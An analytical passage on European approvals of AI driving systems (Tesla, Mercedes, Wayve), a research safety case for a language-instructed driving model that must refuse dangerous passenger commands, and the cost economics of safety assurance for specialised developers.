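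Critics also object that outsiders can't check the evidence. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep its safety file sealed, and RDW cites commercial confidentiality. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation that found the evidence thinner than Tesla claims. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could extend one country's approval to the whole EU. In June, ETSC told ministers that no public evidence showed that the system improved safety or avoided new risks.

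Other EU countries may recognise the Dutch approval before the committee votes. Slovenia did so without testing the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Denmark also recognised the approval, although a Danish motoring association had found what it called a serious error in the system's behaviour, as ETSC reported. Italy's approval in November brought the total to 12 of 27 countries, according to Prior's *Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). Countries that relied on RDW's work share any mistake in it, so the 12 approvals are not independent pieces of evidence.

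EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. France refused the system in July but now plans to vote for it, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* (Loupia, 2026).

The system has changed since its approval. In November, RDW accepted Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 50 km/h street, that lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its braking distance from the maximum speed falls from 27 to 15 metres. Engineers can state and test a limit like this even when they can't inspect how the model chooses a speed.

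Mercedes received German approval for MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO under Regulation 171 in November 2026. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) describes the system as Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which means the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. Germany has also approved a faster version of DRIVE PILOT, Mercedes's Level 3 system (Mercedes-Benz, *Approved*, 2024).

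Leggett (2026), in *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*, reports that Wayve's London service began in September 2026 with a trained private-hire driver overseeing each trip. The cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. Britain opened a permit route for driverless services in May, but Wayve has not used it, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) describes a year-long trial of up to 15 vehicles.

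| System | Where it may drive | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Assisted Driving | Motorways, rural roads and towns in countries that accept it | Constant, with hands off the wheel allowed |
| Mercedes MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO | Motorways and towns in Germany | Constant |
| Wayve with Uber | London, in up to 15 cars | Constant, by a licensed driver |
| Mercedes DRIVE PILOT | German motorways, at up to 95 km/h | Driver may look away but must take over on request |

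The only one of these systems that lets the driver look away has the narrowest operating domain. The approvals for broader systems do not show that an authority would accept the same model without a person watching.

### A safety case for a car that follows instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and ordinary language as input and produces both driving actions and text. A passenger could tell the car to overtake or reverse, and the car may obey when it shouldn't, which is a hazard that a pedestrian detector doesn't have. Yu and colleagues developed safety-case patterns, reusable outlines of an argument, for this problem and applied them to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

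Yu and colleagues began with a hazard analysis of nine situations, such as crossing a junction, changing lanes and reversing. For each one, they rated the harm that a dangerous instruction could cause. Unlike ordinary hazard analysis, theirs also included "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Engineers fill in the situations for their own vehicle, divide each claim into smaller ones and look for evidence for each. For instance, they need evidence that the car will refuse if a passenger says "reverse" while a child is standing behind it.

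The paper gives the structure of this argument but no measurement of how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions. SimLingo would have to refuse about 3,000 varied dangerous instructions without an error to support the claim that it obeys fewer than one in 1,000. Supporting that claim separately for each of the nine situations would take about 27,000 instructions.

Labelling the instructions is another difficulty. Yu and colleagues require engineers to label each instruction as safe or dangerous, but "overtake" is safe on a clear road and dangerous before a blind bend. Engineers therefore have to label combinations of words and scenes, and there is no complete list of either. The model must also detect the danger in the scene, so a vision error can cause it to accept a dangerous instruction even when it interprets the words correctly.

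The claim about safe instructions has a weaker basis. The paper justifies it partly by the need to avoid penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, refusing a safe instruction can be dangerous, for example when a passenger shouts "stop" after noticing a cyclist the camera missed.

The argument covers only the simulator and a car that relies on a camera. Yu and colleagues leave three problems for later work: ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, inconsistent perception, and uncertainty. A manufacturer could avoid much of the problem with instructions by offering a few fixed commands, such as "stop at the next safe place", and checking each one with conventional software. But the car would then lose much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

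### Does strict assurance help specialised developers?

Requiring evidence could help specialised developers compete. A supplier of general-purpose models may not want to disclose its training data, support one version for 30 years or accept legal responsibility for a machine. A smaller company could agree to all three for a single function.

Whether that pays depends largely on how many machines share the cost. Suppose the evidence for one function costs €30 million:

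| Product | Machines sold | Assurance cost per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | 3,000 | €10,000 |
| Airliner | 10,000 | €3,000 |
| Car | 5 million | €6 |

An airline could easily pay €3,000 for a useful safety function, but €10,000 might deter the owner of a small plane. A cost of €6 a car is too small to keep large developers out of the car market. Specialised developers are therefore likely to face the least competition in small markets, where each customer has to pay the most.

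Long approvals also favour well-funded companies. PilotEye, the camera system that detects other aircraft, still appears to be waiting for approval five years after Avidyne applied. RDW approved Tesla's much broader system after about 18 months of testing. Both systems leave a person in control, yet the one with the narrower task did not get a faster decision. The difference probably has more to do with each industry's rules than with the size of the model.

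Broad driving models already attract large investments. Wayve raised $1.2 billion in 2026 from investors that included Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis, and Musa counts three production deals for consumer cars in nine months. A small company would struggle to match that in driving.

General models are also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But this does not reduce the cost of test flights or assessors. If a €35 million project spent €5 million on the model and €30 million on safety evidence, a 13-fold fall in the model's cost would reduce the total by only about 13 percent.

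Companies that specialise in an operating domain may have the better opportunity, whatever the size of their model. Oxa, for example, can limit its tractor's speed and routes in a port much more easily than a carmaker can limit a car's on public roads. A supplier of general-purpose models would have to do the same site-specific work or leave it to a company like Oxa.

Specialised developers can also use general models to build small ones. A general model could label a million images of port workers, and engineers could train a small network on them. The engineers would know where every image came from, and the network could run in a fixed time on a modest computer. But it would learn the general model's labelling mistakes, so people would still have to label the test images.
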